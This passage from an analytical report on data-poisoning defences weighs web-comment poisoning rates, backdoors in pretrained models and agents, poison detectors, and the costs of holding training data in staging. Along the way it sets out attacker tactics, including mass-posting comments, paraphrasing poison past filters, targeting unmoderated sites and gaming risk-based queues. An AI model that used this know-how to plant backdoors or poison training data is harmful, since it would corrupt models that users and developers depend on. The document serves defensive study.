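The 0.13% figure is for an attacker who comments on every page that has a comment section. Graf and colleagues point out that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. This comparison is rough because the first figure is a share of crawled pages and the second is a share of the finished dataset.

At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker who tried pages at random would need about 190,000 attempts to get 250 of them into the training set. Most of those attempts would fail immediately because the page has no comment section. An attacker who chose only pages with comment sections would need to post about 6,300 times, which is feasible with automated tools.

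Planting 6,300 comments would not necessarily install Souly and colleagues' backdoor. Their documents each contained 400 to 900 tokens of gibberish, while a planted comment adds perhaps 50 tokens to a page about something else. Filters might also remove gibberish more often than the fluent questions and answers used for HalfLife.

The estimate may be too high for other reasons. In a breakdown by comment software, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments had forms that accept posts without an account. Counting only these pages would reduce the estimate from 0.13% to about 0.03%. An attacker can register accounts, so the true figure could be higher than 0.03%. However, HalfLife also leaves out spam filters on the website's own server and moderators who delete comments later, both of which could lower it. The estimate also depends on a single curation process, and another developer's filters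 could keep more or less.

Advertising did not work as a route for outside text. The team also examined more than a million advertising slots in stored pages and found no text advertisements, because an advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's code. Even when the team loaded pages in a browser, the advertisers' words did not appear in the extracted text.

### What ordinary filters remove

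Graf and colleagues tested ordinary quality filters, with no holding period and no detector for poison. The filters removed 94.5% of the pages with planted comments and 92.8% of the pages with their original comments. They discard most of the web whether or not anyone has tampered with it, so they reduce the amount of poison without much reducing its proportion to sound text.

Filtering still helps if an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents. An attacker whose pages have a 5.5% chance of passing curation needs about 18 times as many pages as one who faces no filters. Whether a planted comment survives depends more on the page than on the comment itself. When the team had a language model reword planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, survival did not rise significantly. An attacker could gain more by picking pages that look likely to pass.

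The tools also removed duplicate documents, but this did not affect the planted comments, because two pages with the same comment are not duplicates if their articles differ. Comparing individual comments across all the held pages would catch an attacker who posts identical text everywhere, but not one who uses a language model to rephrase it each time.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. This acts as a further filter, and Graf and colleagues measured what it leaves behind:

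| Planted content | Share that survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | 1.2% |
| An exact repetition of the preceding question | 1.0% |
| The trigger in a harmful question and answer | 6.7% |
| A claim that one company or product is better than its rival | 65.3% |

Rewriting training text almost eliminates poison that depends on exact strings, including gibberish. Fluent false claims usually survive because a good paraphrase preserves their meaning. An operator could therefore use rewriting against rare triggers, but would need other evidence to catch propaganda.

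### What remains after post-training

The same team trained models to test the effect of such comments. The poison consisted of short texts that favoured one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus. The researchers pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text from Dolma 3, with poison making up between 0.001% and 0.1% of the tokens. They measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to an answer favouring the attacker's choice than to the same answer with the names swapped. Finally, they post-trained the models on clean example conversations (instruction tuning) and tested them again.

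The table shows how many percentage points the poison added, compared with a clean model of the same size:

| Parameters | Before tuning, 0.001% poison | Before tuning, 0.1% poison | After tuning, 0.001% poison | After tuning, 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
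| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Before instruction tuning, the larger models were at least as easy to influence as the smaller ones. Tuning removed most of the effect, especially in the two largest models, which kept less than 15% of it at the highest dose. The test used only 20 questions for each pair of rivals, so the remaining two or three points could be chance. When the planted text had no labels such as "Q" and "A", the effect disappeared in the largest model.

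Post-training does not always do this, and a later study found the opposite trend. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out commands on a computer. With one kind of trigger, the largest model produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. With another kind, the figure for the largest model was 10.5%.

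As with other backdoors, ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning.

The difference may come from what the models learned. Instruction tuning affects how a model answers ordinary questions, including questions about aircraft, but clean examples that never contain a trigger don't train the model to change its response to that trigger. This explanation is only a guess, because the two teams also used different doses, model sizes and training recipes.

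The three studies can be compared at a similar dose of about half a million poisoned tokens:

| Study and model | Poisoned tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 13 billion parameters | 420,000 | The gibberish backdoor worked; no post-training |
| Graf and colleagues, 1.3 billion parameters | 520,000 | 11.2 points before instruction tuning, 2.3 after |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | 500,000 | The command appeared for 1.4% of prompts after all post-training |

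The last result comes from a single training run with the less effective trigger, but half a million tokens seems enough to have some effect on a pretrained model. Post-training can remove much of that effect, but an operator cannot rely on this, because Hu and colleagues show that the effect of a larger dose can survive. At the highest dose, their attacker had to supply 100 million tokens, roughly 240 times as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Screening that removes most of the poison could therefore prevent some attacks.

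### Detectors for planted examples

Hu and colleagues argue that a filter for pretraining data would need to find nearly all the poison, and that poison written as ordinary prose has few features a filter could detect. The argument is plausible, but their main experiments do not include a filter, so they do not show that filtering fails.

Screening has been measured on fine-tuning datasets, which are small enough to test example by example. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an attack in which a contributor plants examples that make the finished model reveal other people's training data. The study mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 ordinary ones about mathematics and tried several filters, including anomaly detectors and a language model that judged each example's quality.

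Most versions found none of the poison. The best one had an F1 score of 0.378. This score combines precision, the share of flagged examples that really are poisoned, with recall, the share of the poison that the filter finds:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

The anomaly detectors flagged 2% of the examples, about the true share of poison. Precision and recall are nearly equal when a filter flags about as many examples as are poisoned, so the best filter probably found a little over a third of the poison. A real operator would not know what share to flag. The poisoned examples were also relevant and well written, which are the qualities a quality judge checks for.

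Screening works better against cruder attacks. Draganov and colleagues created a poison that survived every data filter they tried. But they confirmed that a language-model judge and a comparison of word frequencies with a reference set stopped standard attacks on fine-tuning data. They found that their own attack's success depended on the share of poisoned examples, not the number, so adding clean data should weaken it. Adding clean data did little against the attack Souly and colleagues used.

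Many filters look for groups of similar examples in a model's internal representation of the data. *GradSentry* (2026) points out that these methods need enough data to form recognisable groups and work poorly when clean examples greatly outnumber poisoned ones. Finding 250 poisoned documents among more than 100 million would be an extreme case.

*GradSentry* scores each fine-tuning example separately. It calculates the gradient, the change that training on the example would make to the model's last layer. It then measures how evenly this change is spread over several independent directions, and removes examples whose change is spread unusually evenly. An operator could calculate an example's score as soon as it arrives, but would need other examples to judge whether the score is unusual.

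A hold would let an operator apply any of these filters more than once. Data that passed in January could be screened again in March with a better detector, or searched for a trigger discovered in the meantime. This benefit depends on detection improving during the hold, and none of these studies tested it.

### Evidence that could arrive while web text waits

The website may delete a planted comment while the operator holds the page. Let $s(h)$ be the share of planted comments that are still online after a hold of length $h$. If the operator downloads each page again at the end and drops any comment that has gone, the HalfLife estimate becomes

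$$P(\text{include after hold})=0.0013\times s(h).$$

If websites deleted 60% of planted comments within a month, a one-month hold would lower the estimate from 0.13% to about 0.05%, and the attacker would have to post two and a half times as many comments for the same result. The 60% is only an illustration, because HalfLife does not measure $s(h)$. An attacker would also prefer neglected sites, where almost nothing gets deleted and $s(h)$ stays close to 1.

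A missing comment doesn't prove an attack either, since the site may have closed its comment section or changed its design. But dropping the comment does little harm, so the operator doesn't need to know why it is missing.

The operator can also compare copies of a page from different crawls. Graf and colleagues suggest treating a page as riskier if new comments have appeared since the previous crawl, but they did not test this. With crawls in January, March and May, an operator could admit text that is in all three, hold a comment that first appears in May, and reject one that appeared in March but was gone by May. The operator could still admit the article while holding its comments. A developer that already has old crawls can do much of this comparison without extra delay.

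An attacker can still post poisoned content early and wait out the holding period. The method also works only if the crawler returns to the same page. The size of a change is weak evidence of its purpose, because website owners often rewrite whole pages for good reasons.

Agreement between independent websites could be a third source of evidence. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), the joint guidance that gave the advice on signed databases and edit freezes, recommends checking for such agreement in web crawls. Carlini and colleagues recommended the same for captioned images.

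Counting the websites that agree on a claim could backfire when the claim appears in comments. The attacker in HalfLife posts the same claim on thousands of unrelated sites, so a simple count would make it look widely supported. An operator would have to count only statements in the main text of each page. Agreement is also easier to fake in languages with few websites, where Graf and colleagues expect a campaign to reach a larger part of the available text.

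The researchers suggest that extraction tools could remove comments entirely or send them through separate filters. This is the simplest defence against planted comments, and it requires no waiting. Removing comments would lose some useful discussions, but it would prevent poisoning through comments wherever the tool recognised the comment section correctly. An operator could also admit articles at once and send only the comments to the staging area.

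### What guidance and working systems provide

In their joint guidance, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and others advise anyone who takes in a dataset to check it first for malicious or inaccurate material, and not to store anything suspicious. Keeping doubtful examples in a staging area conflicts with the advice on storage, but an operator who keeps them away from training jobs still follows its intent.

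NSA also recommends cleaning the data again before every training run, including fine-tuning. It wants publishers of web address lists to download the linked content periodically and remove or flag anything that has changed. It advises freezing edits before a snapshot for long enough for review, but doesn't give a number of days.

The guidance calls filtering at web scale "a best-effort endeavor" and says that prescribing exact methods is impractical. Organisations that cannot check web-crawled data properly should not use them until there are better ways to establish trust in them. Developers should ideally publish their filtering methods with test results, so that outsiders can judge whether a filter finds poison or only removes untidy text.

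NSA also suggests adding more clean data so that they outnumber the poisoned examples, which looks less useful after Souly and colleagues' experiments.

For web-scale data, NIST recommends checking downloads against published hashes and trying to filter out poisoned samples, neither of which requires holding the data back. It warns that finding poisoned samples in a large corpus "may be very difficult".

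In the openly documented curation process for Dolma 3, filters are applied to whole documents, without separating an article from a stranger's comment below it. The filters are meant to improve the training text, and none of them specifically targets poison or involves waiting for outside evidence.

Meta's retraining system is closer to a staging area, because if a batch fails Shankar and colleagues' comparison with data from recent days, an operator can leave it out and keep using the current model.

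The same check would miss 250 poisoned documents among 155 million, because even if all 250 had a property that no clean document had, the share of documents with that property would rise by only 0.00016 percentage points. The operator would have to count the property directly to notice them. A phrase that appeared nowhere in the last crawl and 250 times in the held one would show up in a list of new phrases, but so would the names of new products and politicians, and someone would have to decide which to investigate. A claim reworded on every page might not produce a new phrase at all.

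## What does holding data cost, and how long should it last?

A hold makes the model's training data older, and the operator has to store and test everything in the staging area. Screening also throws away some clean examples. When choosing a holding period, the operator has to weigh these losses against the poison the hold keeps out.

Most measurements of delay come from research on late labels, not poisoning. They are still useful because a model can't train on an example before its label arrives, just as it can't train on one held in a staging area.

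### Malware detectors with late labels

Botacin and Gomes, in *Towards more realistic evaluations*, measured how late labels affect an Android malware detector. They took DREBIN, a widely used collection of apps, ordered the apps by when they first appeared on VirusTotal, and divided them into 250 steps of 500 apps. A drift detector compared the malware detector's answers with the true labels and triggered retraining when it found signs of drift. They then delayed the true labels by between 1 and 81 steps.

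They measured the result as exposure. Let $m(s,d)$ be 1 if the model misses malicious app $s$ at step $d$, and 0 otherwise. After $D$ steps,

$$\text{exposure}=\sum_{d=1}^{D}\sum_{s} m(s,d).$$

An app that the model misses for 20 steps counts 20 times, because users are at risk throughout.

With one drift detector, exposure was 50% higher when labels arrived 81 steps late, about a third of the stream. With another, which is designed to detect drift earlier, a delay of only 61 steps produced the same increase. At longer delays, exposure was as high as with no response to drift.

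Exposure makes these effects look larger than ordinary measures do, because it adds up every past mistake. When Botacin and Gomes compared models with and without retraining, exposure differed by about 50%, but precision in the last step differed by only 20%. For a malware detector, the larger figure may be the fairer one, because a better model this month doesn't help a user whose phone was infected last month. The researchers say a step could stand for a day or for one of several processing jobs in a day, so the results can't be converted into a safe number of days.

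### Image classifiers with late labels

Csaba, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*, tested label delays of 0, 10, 50 and 100 steps on each of four image collections. At each step, their model classified a new batch of images, then trained on a batch whose labels had just arrived and some older images from its memory. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost compared with no delay.

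| Images | 10 steps late | 50 steps late | 100 steps late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, sorted by location (CLOC) | 4.4 | 7.4 | 8.5 |
| Landmarks (CGLM) | 7.9 | 8.9 | 9.4 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 2.8 | 4.8 | 6.7 |
| Yearbook portraits | 5.0 | 20.5 | 34.0 |

On CLOC, accuracy fell from 20.2% with no delay to 11.7% with the longest one. About half of this loss came from the first ten steps of delay. Each step contained 128 images, so ten steps cover only 1,280 of the collection's 39 million images, and the world can't have changed much in that time. Csaba and colleagues mention a likelier explanation from earlier research. Images of the same category arrive in bursts, so a model with no delay can do well by repeating the labels it has just seen, and even a short delay removes this advantage.

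An operator who retrains once a week never had the advantage, so the later part of the curve is the better guide to what they would lose by holding data. That part is much flatter on three of the four collections.

The yearbook portraits are the exception. A delay of 100 steps covered a third of the collection, and men's appearance changed sharply in the 1970s. With the longest delay, accuracy stagnated until portraits showing the new appearance reached the model. Holding data back therefore hurts accuracy most when the data change suddenly and don't change back.

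More computing recovered only part of the lost accuracy. The researchers also tried 12 existing methods that learn from new images before the labels arrive. With the same amount of computing, these methods did no better than ignoring the new images on most of the collections.

Choosing the older examples more carefully worked better. In the team's own method, the model predicts each new image's label, then trains on images from its memory that have that label and similar features. On the landmarks, this recovered all of the loss at a delay of 10 steps and 87% of it at 100 steps. It recovered only 16% to 33% on CLOC and almost nothing on the yearbook portraits.

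This method suits a holding period because the model never trains on the new images. They only influence which admitted examples it trains on. But with any such influence from held data, the operator loses the strict guarantee of a plain hold.

### Advertisements and late purchases

Advertising companies predict which clicks will lead to a purchase, but a customer may take weeks to buy something. *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (Gao and Yang, 2022) used data from the advertising company Criteo to compare a model trained on true labels that arrived 30 days late with one trained on the same labels as if they had been available immediately.

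How serious the 30-day delay appears depends on what the operator measures. The delay raised the log loss, a measure of error in predicted probabilities, by about 3%, from 0.2783 to 0.2876. When the task was to predict how much money a click would bring in, the average bias rose from 3.2% to 20.4%.

On the shopping site Taobao, a model trained on fresh but incomplete labels outperformed one trained on complete but older labels. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction*, compared the two by AUC, which measures how well a model ranks items (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The model that waited seven days for the full record of purchases and updated daily scored 0.8055. The model that trained on each purchase as it happened scored 0.8165, even though only about 40% of the eventual sales value came immediately after the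 click. Part of the difference in scores may come from the more frequent updates rather than the shorter wait.

But training on fresh labels can also make a model worse. Gu, Sheng and colleagues (2021), in *Real Negatives Matter*, tested a model trained on clicks that were labeled after 15 minutes. Any click that had not led to a purchase by then was labeled "no purchase", and the label was never corrected. On Criteo's data, where only 35% of purchases happen within 15 minutes, the model's AUC was 0.7989, compared with 0.8075 for a model that was never updated.

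Their solution, which the online retailer Alibaba has put into use, is to train on each click after 15 minutes and again once the outcome is reasonably certain. They tried waiting 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 days before the second round. Three days worked best, and longer waits needed more storage without improving the results.

An operator worried about poison can't copy the first step, because 15 minutes is enough time for the poison to get in. The second step is a more useful model. The operator can plot how much new evidence arrives on each day of the hold and end the hold when the curve flattens.

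Sometimes that point comes very late. In *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that customers may ask for refunds weeks after a purchase, while the share of clicks that lead to purchases changes from hour to hour. They conclude that models need continuous updates, but the hourly changes are weaker evidence for this than they seem. If purchases drop every night between midnight and 4 a.m., a model trained on month-old data can learn the pattern from the time of day. Old data are a problem mainly when purchases change in ways the data don't already show.

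### Subjects that go out of date

How much a hold costs can vary a great deal within one model. Wang and Feizi trained their headline classifier on the latest month of headlines, then on the latest 12 months, and compared its accuracy on the following month:

| Category | Latest month | Latest 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| All headlines | 54.09% | 53.15% |
| World news | 59.00% | 25.56% |
| Politics | 62.13% | 53.96% |
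| Travel | 52.30% | 62.26% |
| College | 42.30% | 57.28% |

Both versions in this experiment included the newest month, so it tested the length of the training window rather than a delay. It still suggests where a hold would reduce accuracy. Adding older headlines more than halved accuracy on world news but improved it on travel, and a hold would leave the classifier with only older headlines. Overall accuracy changed by less than one point, so an operator who looked only at the average would miss both effects.

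Most of the categories in this collection were also in use for only some of the months. If editors introduce a category in March and the operator holds data for three months, the model can't use that category until June.

None of these experiments retrained a large language model, but retraining schedules give a rough idea of how the effect of a hold would differ. Suppose training takes no time. If an operator replaces a spam filter every day, its newest data are half a day old on average while it is in use, and a 30-day hold makes them 30.5 days old. If a developer replaces a language model once a year, its newest data are already six months old on average, and the same hold makes them seven months old. The language model may lose some recent facts, but the hold increases the age of its data by a much smaller proportion.

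### How large the staging area gets

If examples arrive at a steady rate $\lambda$ and each stays for a time $h$, the number in the staging area is

$$N=\lambda h .$$

If the operator receives one million new examples a day and holds each for 14 days, it stores 14 million examples at any time. At 1 megabyte each, they take up 14 terabytes. Storage is cheap for short texts, but for video its cost may limit how long the hold can be.

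A longer hold doesn't reduce the amount of testing. A million examples still arrive every day, so the operator has to test a million every day. If the tests can handle only 900,000, the backlog grows by 100,000 a day, and after 30 days three million examples are waiting. The operator then has to admit or reject some examples untested, or keep lengthening the hold.

Botacin and Gomes simulated such a shortage. The true labels came from a sandbox, a closed environment in which a suspicious program runs under observation. When the sandbox could handle only 90% of the new apps, the effect on exposure was about the same as delaying every label by 11 steps. At 70%, it was like a delay of 31 steps, and at 50%, like one of 51. A small shortage matters because the backlog grows. At 90%, 50 apps are left over at each step, so 12,500 are waiting by the end of the 250 steps, which is 28 steps of work.

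Botacin and Gomes found a partial remedy in a second classifier, faster than the sandbox, that gave each app a temporary label until the true one arrived. With it, the sandbox's capacity could fall to 70% with little or no increase in exposure. But the model then trains on unverified labels, and an attacker who can fool the second classifier no longer has to wait for the sandbox. The researchers prefer the sandbox wherever it has room, partly because wrong temporary labels could poison the main model.

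### What the tests cost

Some tests take far more computation than others. A distance filter needs one short calculation per example. RONI needs five extra training runs per example, one for each random draw, so screening a million candidates a day takes five million runs. If each run takes a tenth of a second, as it might for a small spam filter, six computers can keep up. If each run takes a minute, the operator needs about 3,500 computers.

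One way to save computing is to test examples in batches. With 100 examples per batch, a million candidates make 10,000 batches, which need 50,000 runs. The operator then tests examples individually only if their batch fails. Let $p$ be the share of poisoned examples and $g$ the batch size. If the poison is spread at random, the share of batches that contain at least one poisoned example is

$$1-(1-p)^g .$$

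When one example in 1,000 is poisoned, about 10% of batches contain poison, and the total is roughly 530,000 runs instead of five million. When three in 100 are poisoned, 95% of batches contain poison, and batching saves almost nothing.

The calculation also assumes that the test can detect the harm from one poisoned example among 100. Often it can't, because the other 99 dilute the effect. An operator who rejects whole batches to avoid the second round of tests loses 99 sound examples for each poisoned one. Grouping examples by source, as Baracaldo and colleagues do, reduces these problems.

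Sampling is cheaper still. If the operator tests a random 1% of a million examples, RONI needs only 50,000 runs. Suppose an attacker has planted 250 poisoned examples. The chance that the sample contains at least one of them is

$$1-0.99^{250}\approx 92\%.$$

But the sample will contain only two or three of the poisoned examples, and the rest will remain in the staging area. Sampling can therefore reveal a large attack, but the operator can't remove it without using the sampled examples to trace the rest. Sampling is also much less likely to detect a small attack. With 20 poisoned examples, the chance of sampling at least one is 18%.

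A risk-based queue reserves the resource-intensive test for the examples that seem to need it most. Botacin and Gomes tried sending the sandbox only the apps that the model classified with low confidence. In the table, 100% is the exposure when the sandbox labels every app immediately. With almost no new labels, exposure was about 175%.

| Apps sent to the sandbox | Average number per step | Exposure with capacity for 50 | Capacity for 200 | Capacity for 500 |
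|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model less than 60% sure | 5 | 174% | 173% | 173% |
| Model less than 80% sure | 48 | 150% | 124% | 125% |
| Model less than 90% sure | 261 | 147% | 125% | 105% |
| All apps | 500 | 139% | 114% | 100% |

With room for 200 apps per step, labelling the 48 least certain ones gave about two thirds of the benefit of labelling everything. That fell to one third when there was room for only 50. The average number of uncertain apps was still within that limit, but they probably arrive in bursts, and those that don't fit have to wait. A queue therefore needs more capacity than the average load requires.

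Selecting apps was also worse than sending all of them at every capacity shown, so it saves sandbox time but doesn't improve detection. The exact sizes of these effects are doubtful. At a capacity of 300 apps, sending everything raised exposure by only 4%, but in their other analysis, the researchers treat the same shortage as equivalent to a delay of 41 steps.

Attackers can also exploit a risk-based queue. The queue skips examples that the model classifies confidently, so an attacker who can query the model can choose poisoned examples that it will skip. Or the attacker can fill the queue with many strange but harmless examples. Testing a random share of the low-risk examples helps with the first problem, and limiting the number of queued examples from each source helps with the second.

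Human reviewers' time is the scarcest resource. Botacin and Gomes, citing antivirus companies, report that human analysts can handle only about 80 queries a day. If screening flags one example in 1,000 as suspicious, a stream of a million examples a day produces 1,000 cases to review, more than 12 times that number.

### Sound data that look suspicious

Most tests flag examples that differ from earlier data. New topics and new kinds of attack also differ, so screening can reject the examples the model most needs to learn from. In the sandbox results, the model was less than 80% sure about under 10% of the apps in the stream, but a filter that rejected those apps as abnormal would have removed most of the benefit of retraining.

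The overall false-rejection rate can hide this. Suppose a million sound files arrive, of which 5,000 belong to a new family of malware. A filter rejects 3,000 of the new family and 7,000 of the others:

| Files | Number | Rejected | False-rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New malware family | 5,000 | 3,000 | 60% |
| All others | 995,000 | 7,000 | 0.7% |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1% |

The numbers are invented. An operator who saw only the 1% would think the filter was working well, even though the detector had learned little about the new family.

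A longer hold can help the operator judge examples on new topics. On the first day, a few articles about an unknown politician look odd. Two weeks later there may be thousands from many publishers, and the operator can see that they belong together. An unusual result is therefore a better reason to extend the hold than to reject the example, as is a high revert score on Wikipedia.

Rare groups don't benefit in this way, because they stay rare. If a speech-recognition service rejects most recordings in an uncommon dialect this month, it will probably do so next month. If the operator then builds the next reference set from admitted examples, the set will contain few recordings in that dialect, so new ones will look just as unusual as before.

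To find out how much legitimate data the filter wrongly rejects, the operator can have people check a random sample of the rejected examples and calculate the false-rejection rate for each topic, language or file type. This takes staff time, but without it the operator can't tell whether the filter is removing poisoned examples or just uncommon ones.

### Choosing a holding period

The best holding period is the one with the lowest total cost. Let $H$ be the harm per day from malicious examples if there were no hold, $s(h)$ the share of them that survive a hold of length $h$, and $L(h)$ the loss per day from older data. The total is

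$$C(h)=H\,s(h)+L(h).$$

It is worth extending the hold by another day as long as this prevents more harm than it adds in staleness.

The following illustrative example sets $H$ at 100 points a day. For the first day, it uses the Wikipedia reversion data, in which 32% of reverted edits survived an hour and 10% survived a day. The survival figures after the first day and all the staleness costs are invented. The last three columns show the total cost under different assumptions about staleness.

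| Hold | Harm from surviving edits | Total if staleness costs 5 points per day of hold | Total if it costs 1 point per day of hold | Total if it costs 4 points for the first day and 0.2 for each later day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 hour | 32 | 32.2 | 32.0 | 32.2 |
| 1 day | 10 | **15** | 11 | 14 |
| 3 days | 6 | 21 | **9** | 10.4 |
| 7 days | 4 | 39 | 11 | **9.2** |
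| 14 days | 3 | 73 | 17 | 9.6 |
| 30 days | 2 | 152 | 32 | 11.8 |

The best hold is one day if freshness is valuable, and three days if it is worth a fifth as much. The last column is modeled on the pattern that Csaba and colleagues found on CLOC and the landmarks, where the first part of a delay caused most of the harm. Waiting longer then adds little harm, so the best hold is a week.

Subtle edits that nobody ever reverts would add the same harm to every row, so they wouldn't change which hold length is best. Attackers who choose pages with few moderators would raise the survival figures, and higher figures usually favour a longer hold.

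How long to hold data also depends on how quickly outside evidence arrives. For malware, Botacin and Gomes cite one study suggesting that antivirus companies would accept a delay of a week, and another that found a response time of around 19 days for half of the antivirus products. A one-week hold would end before many products had responded. An operator could extend the hold for just the files that few antivirus engines have flagged.

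### Different holds for different sources

Work on advertising systems gives some support for using more than one waiting time. Gu and colleagues allow a different waiting time for each product, because customers take longer to decide on expensive ones. Gao and Yang divided the 30 days after a click into five periods and trained a separate model to predict the purchases in each, so they could train the model for the first day without waiting for data from the later periods. Adding up the five predictions removed about 60% of the extra log loss that a single 30-day wait caused.

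A similar division by source can help against poisoning. In the example above with staleness at 5 points per day, the best single hold was one day, with a loss of 15 points. Suppose trusted sources supply 80% of the value of fresh data but only 5% of the malicious examples, and unknown sources supply the rest.

| Source | Best hold | Harm from surviving examples | Loss from staleness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
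| Trusted | 1 hour | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Unknown | 3 days | 5.7 | 3.0 | 8.7 |
| Both | | 7.3 | 3.2 | 10.5 |

Using two holding periods reduces the loss from 15 points to 10.5, or by 30%. If the sources also supply examples in proportion to their value and a million examples arrive each day, the staging area holds about 630,000 examples instead of a million.

A second rule produces this saving only because the trusted sources supply a much smaller share of the attacks than of the useful data. If they supplied 80% of both, the same holding period would be best for each group.

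Attackers also have a reason to use whichever route is faster, for example by taking over a trusted account. Let $q$ be the share of malicious examples that come through trusted sources. With holds of one hour and three days, the total cost is

$$32q+6(1-q)+3.2\approx 9.2+26q .$$

This is below 15 when $q$ is less than about 22%. If attackers send half of their material through trusted accounts, the total rises to about 22 points, and the operator would have done better with a one-day hold for everyone. A source should therefore earn the shorter hold over several months and lose it as soon as someone finds a malicious example in its data.
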